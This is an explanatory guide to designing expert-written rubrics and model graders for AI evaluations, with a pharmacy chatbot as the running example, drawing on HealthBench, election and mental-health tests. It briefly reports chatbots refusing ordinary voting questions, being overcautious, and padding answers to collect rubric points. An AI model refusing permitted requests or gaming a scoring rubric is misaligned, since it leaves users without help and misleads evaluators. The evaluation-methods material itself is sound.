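The same four responses average 0.27, 0.40 or 0.33, depending on a rule that a developer might choose without consulting anyone. Published HealthBench results also use different rules. Inspect Evals lets the score for a single response be negative and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, limit each response's score before averaging. They work for Synduct, which sells a clinical assistant, and report that it scored 0.68 on the 1,000 hardest conversations, against 0.46 for GPT-5.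 Negative scores are common on hard cases, so limiting each score will raise the average, and results from the two methods aren't comparable.

The pharmacists should also check whether the ranking makes sense. Response B tells the customer to get help but also recommends aspirin, and it ranks below response C, which never tells the customer to get help. If the pharmacists think B is the safer answer, the weights are wrong.

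Adding criteria can weaken a penalty by accident. In this rubric, recommending aspirin lowers the score by 8/15, or 53 percentage points. If somebody adds another 15 points for politeness, clear layout and storage advice, the same mistake lowers the score by only 27 percentage points. The pharmacists therefore need to review the penalties whenever the rubric grows.

Even sensible weights let good features make up for a serious omission. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician reports that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and that their oxygen level is falling. The AI's reply doesn't give an early, clear emergency referral, but it still scores 0.5 because it meets the rubric's only other criterion, which is also worth five points. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, partly addresses this by giving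 no credit to responses that meet fewer than 10 criteria, a threshold that physicians helped set. This prevents responses from earning points for meeting only a few easy criteria, but a response could meet ten and still miss the most important one, so dangerous errors still need their own rule.

### More physicians for each case

OpenAI changed the division of labour in HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026 for conversations with clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for medical staff, describes three phases. One physician creates the conversation, writes the rubric and gives a rating from 1 to 7. Another independently reviews the case for realism, difficulty and rubric quality. In the last phase, physicians resolve ambiguities and confirm that the content is clinically accurate. At least three physicians adjudicate every case.

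This gives someone a chance to question an odd criterion or weight before it affects a score. The process also takes a lot of physicians' time. The 190 contributors considered 15,079 candidate cases and kept 525, or about one in 29. A small team can use a second reader without screening that many candidates.

OpenAI again kept the scoring method, and it added a penalty for length because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. A response loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so one with 3,000 characters loses 2.9 points. When OpenAI set GPT-5.4 to write at medium instead of low length, its answers grew by about 1,300 characters and gained 3.9 points. The penalty for that much extra text is 3.8 points, nearly all of the gain. But how long an answer can be before it stops helping is partly for practitioners to judge, since a hospital specialist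 may welcome a 3,000-character answer that a frightened customer wouldn't finish.

At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 without it, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores and notes that OpenAI was testing its own models on its own benchmark. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of healthcare tests from November, has adopted the 525 cases and the length-adjusted score.

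A score of 59 doesn't mean that 59% of answers in ordinary use are good. About a third of the cases came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural rate. That selection helps separate strong models, but it distorts the failure rate, as deliberately tricky messages would in the pharmacy's test.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) gives more of the work to a model. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed 100 tasks for AI agents that work in patient records. For each task, a physician went through a checklist and commented on each item. An AI agent then revised the task, and a physician decided whether to approve the result. This saves physicians from having to rewrite tasks, but they may overlook problems that the checklist omits.

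### Separate jobs and traceable evidence

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes Med Evidence Bench, whose clinicians had separate roles. Two of the 14 defined the scope and the principles for writing criteria. Seven specialists wrote the criteria, three clinicians verified the evidence behind them, and two independent reviewers settled disputes. All the physicians declared any conflicts of interest, including those involving the models under test, and nobody with a direct conflict took part in the final decision on the affected criterion.

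The person who writes a criterion isn't the only one who judges whether the evidence supports it. Each criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a specific version of a guideline, textbook or similar document, from a controlled collection of about 40,000. A model checks the link and marks the criterion "verified", "insufficient evidence" or "applicability mismatch". The last label means that the guideline is real but doesn't apply, for example, because it concerns adults and the patient is a child. Physicians review every finding and resubmit the criterion until the evidence is complete.

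This answers the objection in *GAPS* without removing physicians from the writing. It should also make updates easier, because a team can look up which criteria depend on a changed guideline. The researchers have not yet tried this across successive versions.

The benchmark has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. Of the ten systems tested, Baichuan-M4 had the highest overall score, 0.563. All ten correctly answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions on guidelines, but the best score on real laboratory reports was 0.447.

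Part of that drop comes from how the physicians wrote the criteria. The models averaged only 0.165 on criteria for matching a case to evidence. These required a response to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. The researchers defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is a good reason to want a source, but a fairer test would ask for it in the prompt.

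### Deriving criteria from finished work

Writing every rubric from scratch is slow, and experts leave out tacit standards. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by taking criteria from documents that finance professionals had already produced. Practitioners supply the documents, and models do most of the remaining work.

The team, from Alibaba Cloud, collected 1,723 public documents from China's financial industry, covering 57 occupations. The team required at least 20 documents for each occupation, from three or more institutions and written by people who did that job. A model listed the features that made each document professional, and the team kept those that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents. Stock analysts' reports, for example, always include a section on risks, even when nobody asks for one. A model then turned these features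 into criteria.

An occupation's rubric can serve many tasks, so for a new task the team reuses 60 to 70% of the criteria and generates only those specific to the assignment. Wang and colleagues estimate that this cuts the work from about four hours per task to 35 minutes. They did not report timing people who built rubrics both ways, so the estimate is rough. The pharmacy chain could similarly reuse "Asks who the medicine is for" for most dosing questions, but the criterion about two strengths of ramipril for very few.

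Using finished work helps more when the type of document is less familiar. Wang and colleagues compared the method with one in which a model saw only the task prompt and wrote a rubric of up to the same length. They measured what share of professional standards each rubric covered, using standards taken from documents that neither method had used. In 30 occupations with familiar kinds of documents, such as marketing material, the difference was small (90.7% against 89.2%). In 27 with more specialised documents, such as regulatory filings, coverage was 99.1% with finished work and 78.0% without. A team can therefore skip collecting documents for ordinary writing tasks.

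However, no independent practitioners checked these rubrics, and models extracted the standards on both sides of the comparison. Frequency is also an imperfect guide to quality. If most pharmacies hand out leaflets with the warning at the bottom, this method could turn that bad habit into a criterion, while a rare but excellent practice would fall below the 60% cut-off. Someone from the profession should at least review the list and remove the bad habits.

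On the first 20 tasks, the human documents scored 73.7 out of 100 and the best AI agent, Codex, scored 70.3. The confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't show which is better.

### Good and bad criteria

However a team divides the work, somebody has to word the criteria so that a grader can apply them. The table shows some common faults in wording, with the pharmacy chatbot as the example.

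| Fault | Weak criterion | What goes wrong | Better criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Gives appropriate safety advice | Graders decide for themselves what "appropriate" means | Tells the customer to get emergency help now |
| Double-barrelled | Explains that the two tablets make up one dose and says to keep taking both | A response that does one of the two has no clear score | Two criteria, each with its own points |
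| Overlapping | "Warns about bleeding" and "Says that black stools can be a sign of bleeding" | One sentence earns points twice | Only the second |
| Satisfiable without competence | Recommends speaking to a pharmacist | A stock sentence at the end of every answer earns the points | Says what the pharmacist needs to check, and why |
| Unrequested | Names the guideline that supports the advice | A correct answer loses points for omitting something nobody asked for | Drop it, or have the customer ask for a source |

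Graders can disagree about how to score a double-barrelled criterion when a response meets only half of it. In one HealthBench conversation that Ravichandran and colleagues present, a user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. One criterion, worth five points, requires the response to answer the query and recommend professional advice. The researchers' assistant declined to give a diagnosis and suggested seeing a professional. The grader gave it all five points, citing only that suggestion, but another grader could reasonably have given it none.

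Overlap is sometimes deliberate. In another conversation, a patient with haemophilia is bleeding and losing blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences and subtracts 10 if the response never does. A response that first mentions help in its fifth sentence gets 0, so the two criteria create a three-step scale, even though they look like double counting. The drawback is that this one behaviour can move the score by 20 points when the whole rubric has only 25 positive points. Physicians may well want that, but they should choose it knowingly. The stricter rules for Med Evidence Bench forbid scoring the same medical claim twice within an item.

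A criterion can be made less vague by including the fact that the answer must contain. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs the model that writes its rubrics to require that an answer "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL", not just that it mentions the creatinine value (a blood measure of kidney function). The instructions also call for at least one criterion on reasoning or recommendations, and one that checks for dangerous advice when the decision affects safety. If the right conclusion is debatable, the criterion should test the reasoning instead.

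Wang and colleagues want two independent graders to have at least a 90% chance of giving the same score on each criterion. Even at 90%, if disagreements on different criteria were independent, two graders would agree on every criterion in a ten-criterion rubric only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

Sources disagree about how finely to split criteria. The physicians behind Med Evidence Bench broke each judgement into the smallest parts that a grader could score. Wang and colleagues warn that splitting a long financial report this finely could produce more than 1,000 items. They allow a single criterion to award 0 to 4 points, one for each of four named risk measures that a report includes. Counting works when the items matter about equally. It would work poorly for the blood-thinner case, where a response could earn most of the points but leave out the instruction to get help.

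Criteria sometimes need to be linked so that points are hard to earn without competence. Suppose a chatbot tells the ramipril customer to keep taking both tablets because a double dose is harmless. The advice is right by luck, but it earns 3 points under the rubric in the opening example. The pharmacists could require the response to also explain that the tablets make up one dose before it earns those points. Wang and colleagues similarly count later points only if they are consistent with earlier steps. Linking criteria makes grading harder, so it is best kept for errors that matter.

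### Why criteria change when people see outputs

Even carefully worded criteria will probably change once the pharmacists start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching people use their own tool, EvalGen. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several graders for each one, as code or as instructions to a model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the graders that best match those marks.

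Nine developers with experience building products on language models took part, none of them as a domain expert. They evaluated a model that picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described them. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that contained anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to decide whether a rule against hashtags covered that. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

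Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Nobody can list in advance every way a model might fail. A rule can also seem clear until a borderline output comes up.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have let the participants settle on a final list of criteria. The participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, so a new model or prompt could start the process again. The researchers compare this with courts, which keep refining a legal standard as new cases arrive, and with teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they read pupils' work.

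The study was small, the task was simple, and the participants weren't responsible for patients or customers. It can't show how much experts' criteria would drift over several weeks. But the dietitians and mathematics teachers in Szymanski and colleagues' study also revised their criteria after reading responses, so drift isn't limited to developers.

Some of these changes improve a test and others weaken it. A pharmacist who reads an answer telling a customer with black stools to drive to hospital, and adds a criterion against that advice, has discovered a harm. But if the pharmacist reads 30 answers with the emergency advice in the fifth sentence and starts to find that acceptable, exposure to the chatbot's answers has lowered the pharmacist's standard. Changing "all" to "most" in the proper-noun rule may have weakened the test in this way. A simple safeguard is to show any loosened criterion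 to a pharmacist who hasn't seen the outputs and ask whether it is still strict enough.

### Pilot, revise, freeze and version

Since criteria will change, a team should make most of the changes before the results count. The pharmacists first write criteria from the messages alone. They then grade a pilot set of responses, revise the criteria, and grade the whole pilot set again, because the first grades were based on the old criteria. One participant in the EvalGen study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. At six minutes per response, two pharmacists who each grade 30 responses twice will spend 12 hours in total, which fits within the 30 hours set aside for revisions in the balanced plan.

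The team then freezes everything that affects the score. Med Evidence Bench froze its items, criteria, weights, safety rules, prompts, grading procedure and length adjustment on 1 May 2026, before testing any model.

Criteria shaped by one model's outputs in the pilot can be biased for or against that model. If the pharmacists pilot only with Model A, they may get used to its late emergency advice and loosen the criterion, which would favour Model A. If they instead add five penalties for mistakes typical of Model A, Model B gets an undeserved advantage, because its own mistakes never came up in the pilot and go unpenalised. HealthBench Professional has a related weakness, since physicians rated the difficulty of its cases against OpenAI's own models. OpenMFM warns that this may distort comparisons with other companies' models.

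Wang and colleagues had the same problem when evaluating human work. Their task rubrics drew on one professional's document, so that document winning a comparison would have been "close to tautological". For the main comparison, they instead used criteria from other documents of the same type.

The pharmacy chain can reduce the bias by piloting with several models and including some answers that pharmacists wrote. It should also record which criteria existed before anyone saw an output. The developers can then score each model twice, first with the original criteria and then with all of them. If the ranking changes, the pharmacists need to review the added criteria before anyone picks a model.

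A frozen rubric goes out of date as guidelines change and new models fail in new ways. The team can collect proposed changes and release them together as a numbered version, perhaps twice a year or right after a serious incident. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the developers have to grade older models again with the new version. They should save every response from the start so that they can still do this if a company withdraws a model. Rerunning the model grader costs little, but the team also has to pay pharmacists to check it again on every criterion that changed, which costs more.

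## Extending expert tests with automated scoring

At 30 minutes per test case, 60 hours of pharmacists' time produces 120 cases. A language model can write hundreds more in a few minutes and grade the answers. The pharmacists still have to check that the new cases address their concerns and that the grades match the ones they would give. Anthropic's work on elections and OpenAI's on mental health are the best-documented attempts to extend experts' tests this way.

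### From a few expert questions to hundreds

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how the company prepared for that year's elections. It calls the expert part of the work Policy Vulnerability Testing, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* still lists this among the company's practices. One of the outside experts was Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The work went through these steps:

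1. Anthropic and the experts chose a subject, such as how to register and vote.
2. The experts wrote questions and tried each one several times. They began with what an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of ID Ohio accepts, and then tried to misuse the model.
3. They recorded the responses, judged their accuracy and bias, and wrote down the correct answer, or the preferred one if the question was subjective.
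4. Both sides met to discuss the results and agreed on about ten changes.
5. Anthropic gave a language model a handful of the experts' questions, and the model wrote hundreds more in the same format.
6. Staff read a sample of the generated questions and answers, and went back to the experts when checking them took specialist knowledge.
7. After changing the model, Anthropic ran the tests again.

The model wrote more than 700 questions about elections in the European Union. Anthropic reviewed a random sample of 64 and judged 57 of them (89%) to be relevant extensions of the experts' work. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 95%, so somewhere between 40 and 145 of the 700 questions could be irrelevant.

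Anthropic accepts that this adds noise and says that the large number of questions makes up for it. That is true only if the irrelevant questions are about as hard as the others. Suppose 11% of the test consists of irrelevant general-knowledge questions that a chatbot always gets right, and it answers 80% of the relevant questions correctly. Its expected score is 0.89 × 80 + 0.11 × 100, or 82.2%. With 700 questions, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the interval still includes the true figure of 80%. With 7,000 questions, the margin shrinks to 0.9 points but the score is still 2.2 points too high, so the interval no longer includes 80%.

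Removing the irrelevant questions would work better than adding more. At 20 seconds each, one person could read all 700 in about four hours. Missing topics are a harder problem, because no sample of the questions can show what they are. The model imitates the experts' examples, so if none of those examples is about voters who recently moved house, the 700 new questions may not cover them either.

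Anthropic used the generated questions to measure two changes. The first was adding the date Claude's knowledge ends to its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic reports a 47.2% improvement in how often Claude mentioned that date when it should. The second was training the model to refer people to authoritative sources. Referrals improved by 10.4% from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, but those models differ in much more than this training. Both figures measure whether an answer includes a particular statement, which the model can add even when the answer is wrong.

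### Voting questions in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes newer tests. One used 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Another checked whether the models would search the web when asked more than 200 questions about the US midterms, each worded three ways. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. A search can find an old page, and a model can misread a current one, so this result doesn't establish Anthropic's conclusion that people who ask about the midterms consistently get up-to-date information. Neither test measured how often Claude's answers on voting rules were correct.

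Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on an outside test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. For the same questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English.

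The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported in mid-October that Anthropic would add official voting information to Claude, so the October error rate may not describe the answers voters got by Election Day. Gardner also saved the full methodology for a final report, so readers in October could not judge the grading.

Gardner doesn't say whether the researchers used the public chatbots or the companies' developer interfaces. The choice could matter for Claude, because Anthropic's consumer website shows voters a banner pointing them to an official source, and a developer interface may not. Publishing error rates from both, for the same questions on the same days, would show how much the choice of interface matters.

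In 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the testers rated about half of the responses inaccurate. The organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. They used the interfaces because other companies build services on them. A pharmacy chain with a chatbot on its website should test it on the site, with its search, banners and instructions switched on.

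An error rate also doesn't count answers that are correct but incomplete. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the midterms, found incomplete and inconsistent responses to common voter questions even though accuracy was improving.

The mix of questions also changes as an election approaches. In a week's sample that Anthropic described in October, 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer website were about elections or voting (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). On Election Day, the share was more than 5% (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026). People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote on judges and ballot measures than in better-known contests. A test that a model expanded from questions about voter ID would contain few requests like that.

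### OpenAI's tests on mental-health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a larger collaboration, in which more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners worked on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Some wrote ideal responses or rated the safety of models' responses, and others analysed responses or advised on the approach.

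OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and what desired and undesired responses look like. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is becoming attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships or obligations.

OpenAI lists five steps: it defines the problem, begins to measure it, has outside experts review the definitions and policies, changes the model, and continues to measure. Because the outside review comes after measurement has begun, reviewers can react to real conversations, which helps because people's criteria change when they see real outputs. But the first definitions determine which conversations the company finds and counts. If those definitions leave out a form of distress, the reviewers may never see an example of it. OpenAI reports that clinicians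 endorsed its areas of focus, but it doesn't report what they changed in the guides. A team that follows this order should treat its first measurements as provisional and save the responses so that it can score them again under the revised definitions.

OpenAI evaluated the updated GPT-5 in three ways. Clinicians compared its responses with those of the older GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the updated model and the 15 August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI also estimated how much the model's responses had changed in ordinary use.

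| Area | Undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Compliance with the guides, graded automatically (August GPT-5, then new GPT-5) | Non-compliant responses in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% fewer (677 responses) | 27%, then 92% | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (630 responses) | 77%, then 91% | 65% fewer |
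| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (507 responses) | 50%, then 97% | About 80% fewer |

In the first row, the improvement looks much larger in the automated grader's results than in the clinicians', partly because the two are reported differently. The clinicians' figure is a relative reduction, while the automated grader's figures are compliance rates before and after. A rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means that non-compliance falls from 73% to 8%, a relative reduction of 89%. The same calculation gives 61% for suicide and self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance.

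The converted figures still can't be compared directly with the clinicians' 39%, 52% and 42%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated grader compared it with the August GPT-5. If the August version did worse than GPT-4o on these conversations, the automated improvement would look larger even with perfect grading. The two sets of conversations may also differ in difficulty. And OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates for the clinicians' figures, so "39% fewer" could mean a fall from 50% to about 31% or from 10% to about 6%.

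The two kinds of grader may also apply different standards. OpenAI uses the guides both to teach the model and to measure it, so the 92% score mainly shows that the model learned what the guides describe. If a guide is wrong about what helps a person with mania, the model can follow it perfectly and still get a high automated score. Clinicians can notice such a mistake if they judge responses by their own standards rather than the guide's. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need clinicians and the automated grader to score the same responses from all three models. The post doesn't report how often the two agreed on a response.

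The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how common undesired responses were. If each clinician rated half of the responses undesired, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% would be well above that. If each rated only a fifth undesired, they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

OpenAI selected the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use, where the relevant conversations are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in a million. Suppose a detector finds 90 of these but also flags one in 1,000 of the other messages. It would flag about 1,090 messages, of which only about 8% would be real cases. With so many false positives, a small change in the detector could greatly change the estimated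 rate, as OpenAI warns.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), deals with risks that become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. OpenAI now has a model write short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write a summary, how much earlier context matters and how long it stays relevant, which are clinical questions that a developer could easily have treated as storage settings.

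In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in the first category and 52% in the second. OpenAI gives no starting levels. The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, but the post doesn't say whether clinicians or a model gave the scores. Accuracy matters because a wrong fact in a summary can affect the next conversation. OpenAI also checked everyday chats, where users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. The pharmacy chain's messages about minor complaints serve a similar purpose, since they show when a chatbot has become too cautious.

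### Checking a model grader against experts

A pharmacy team can avoid the main gap in OpenAI's published figures by having people and the model grader score the same responses. The balanced plan's 60 hours of checking allow 600 gradings at six minutes each, enough for two pharmacists to grade the same 300 responses. They grade independently, without seeing the model's verdict, and then resolve any disagreements.

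These responses have to be a held-out sample, meaning that nobody used them to write or adjust the grader's instructions. EvalGen, the tool that Shankar and colleagues built, picks the graders that best match a user's marks. If a team then measures agreement on those same marks, it will overestimate how well the grader performs on new responses. Holding out whole test cases is safest, because ten answers to one message resemble each other. The team can use the responses from its pilot to adjust the grader.

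Suppose the pharmacists find that 30 of the 300 responses delay urgent care. The table compares two hypothetical graders with one that passes every response.

| | Grader A | Grader B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays caught, out of 30 | 18 | 27 | 0 |
| Good responses wrongly flagged, out of 270 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| Raw agreement with the pharmacists | 94% | 86% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0 |
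| Macro F1 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Share of delays missed | 40% | 10% | 100% |

Raw agreement is misleading here. The grader that passes everything agrees with the pharmacists 90% of the time, because 90% of the responses are good. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Grader A flags 8% of the responses and the pharmacists flag 10%. They would agree on 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 83.6% of the responses by chance. They actually agree on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or 0.63.

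Macro F1 handles the imbalance differently. For each verdict, it combines precision (how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It then averages the F1 for "delay" and the F1 for "no delay", giving both equal weight. Random guessing scores 0.5 at best.

Grader A does better on all three overall measures, but it misses 12 of the 30 dangerous responses, while Grader B misses three. If the chain wants to know whether the chatbot is safe enough to work without a pharmacist, B is the better choice, as long as a pharmacist rereads the responses it flags. Rereading the 67 it flagged here would take under seven hours. A developer who picks the grader with the best kappa would choose A, so the pharmacists should set a limit on missed delays before anyone compares graders.

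The team can also use the error rates to correct the score. Grader B flags 22% of the responses, more than twice the true share. The correction is:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For Grader B, that is (0.223 − 0.148) ÷ (0.90 − 0.148), or 10%. The formula works only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the chatbot being tested as it did in the check. A chatbot with a different style may need a new check.

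Thirty delays are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. With three missed out of 30, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 26%. To find more delays, the pharmacists could grade more responses from weak chatbots, or more responses that at least one of several graders flagged. They should also grade some randomly chosen responses, because a sample of only flagged responses would leave out any delay that every grader missed. The miss and false-alarm rates are still useful in a sample with extra delays, but raw agreement no longer shows how often the ratings would agree in ordinary use.

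### How well graders have matched experts

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's grader by comparing its verdicts on the consensus criteria with those of physicians. Macro F1 was 0.709, which is well above guessing, but this figure combines errors that have opposite effects on the score. For example, the score goes up if the grader wrongly decides that a reply tells the patient to get help, and down if it wrongly decides that a reply recommends aspirin. Anyone using HealthBench to judge safety needs the two error rates separately. The grader may also do worse on the thousands of criteria that one physician wrote alone, because several physicians had already agreed on the consensus criteria.

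Earlier automated graders that worked without a rubric did worse. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two responses to each of 25 requests in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, while the dietitians agreed among themselves 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Random guessing would match the experts about 50% of the time.

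Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, or one request out of 25. With so few requests, the interval around 64% runs from about 45% to 80%, so we can't tell from the study how far GPT-4 was behind the experts. The explanations are more informative. One psychologist called a response harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and repeated details that matched the request. It also tended to treat a longer answer as a clearer one, while the experts worried about overwhelming the client.

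GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer graders do much better when given good criteria. In the RubricBench study, GPT-5.1 did well with human-written rubrics, but with its own rubrics it did barely better than guessing. A team that upgrades its grader without giving it expert criteria may therefore gain little.

### Tools that write the evaluation

Some tools, such as Weval, now do nearly all the work of turning an expert's description into a score. Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, needs only a description of a behaviour. Models then invent scenarios, hold the conversations with the system under test and grade the transcripts. A pharmacist may need a developer's help to install and configure Bloom the first time.

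A pharmacist might suspect that the chatbot recommends products containing an ingredient the customer already takes. With such a tool, they could describe the problem and read 50 conversations in one afternoon. Previously, they would have had to persuade a developer that the idea was worth a week's work. Experts can therefore explore many more suspicions and drop those that prove unfounded.

The tool can't show whether its invented customers resemble real ones, and it can show that its grader is reliable only if the pharmacist grades a sample. If the tool writes new scenarios on every run, the test changes each time, so comparing two versions of the chatbot means saving one set of scenarios and reusing it. A developer's advice is still useful on these points, even if the developer no longer writes any code.

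### Where model judgement still falls short

A tool that plans an evaluation also has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and there is no answer key for that. AI safety researchers have the same problem when they choose between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make the same choices as experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left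 92 pairs.

This filtering accounted for much of the agreement. At first, one researcher's preference matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. Among strongly confident judgements made after discussion, the figure was 68%, and on the final 92 pairs it was an estimated 77%. A stricter comparison, using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs. A pharmacy team could use the same confidence question, which takes its experts a few seconds per response. But the filter removes the hard cases, so a high agreement rate afterwards doesn't show how well experts agree on those.

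Even on these relatively clear pairs, models scored only about 41% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and the researchers is hard to explain by chance.

Baig and colleagues found that the errors came partly from sensitivity to order. Some models changed their stated probability by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. A team can reduce this effect by running every comparison in both orders, as the researchers did, although the models most sensitive to order still scored worse.

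Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs. The models that wrote criteria for dietitians and teachers had a similar weakness, since they mostly turned the wording of the request into requirements.

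A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test limited both the researchers and the models too much. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. This is a fair criticism if the test is meant to measure considered judgement. The labels are also expert preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which produce better research. Still, a model that can't predict what experts prefer is a poor substitute for asking them.

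A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it makes this kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. When the pharmacy chain replaces its grader with a newer model, it should repeat the check on the pharmacists' 300 responses before relying on the new scores.

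## When experts disagree or the answer key is wrong

The check on the model grader treats the pharmacists' verdicts as correct. But two pharmacists can grade the same response differently, or agree and both be wrong. OpenAI's HealthBench data show how often physicians disagree.

### How often physicians split

To test HealthBench's grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether responses met the consensus criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 pairs of a response and one of 34 criteria. Physicians judged that the response met the criterion 77.0% of the time, and they disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the pairs.

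Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual physicians' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, and the difficulty of the criterion explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. A team therefore can't reduce disagreement much by finding its harshest grader. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

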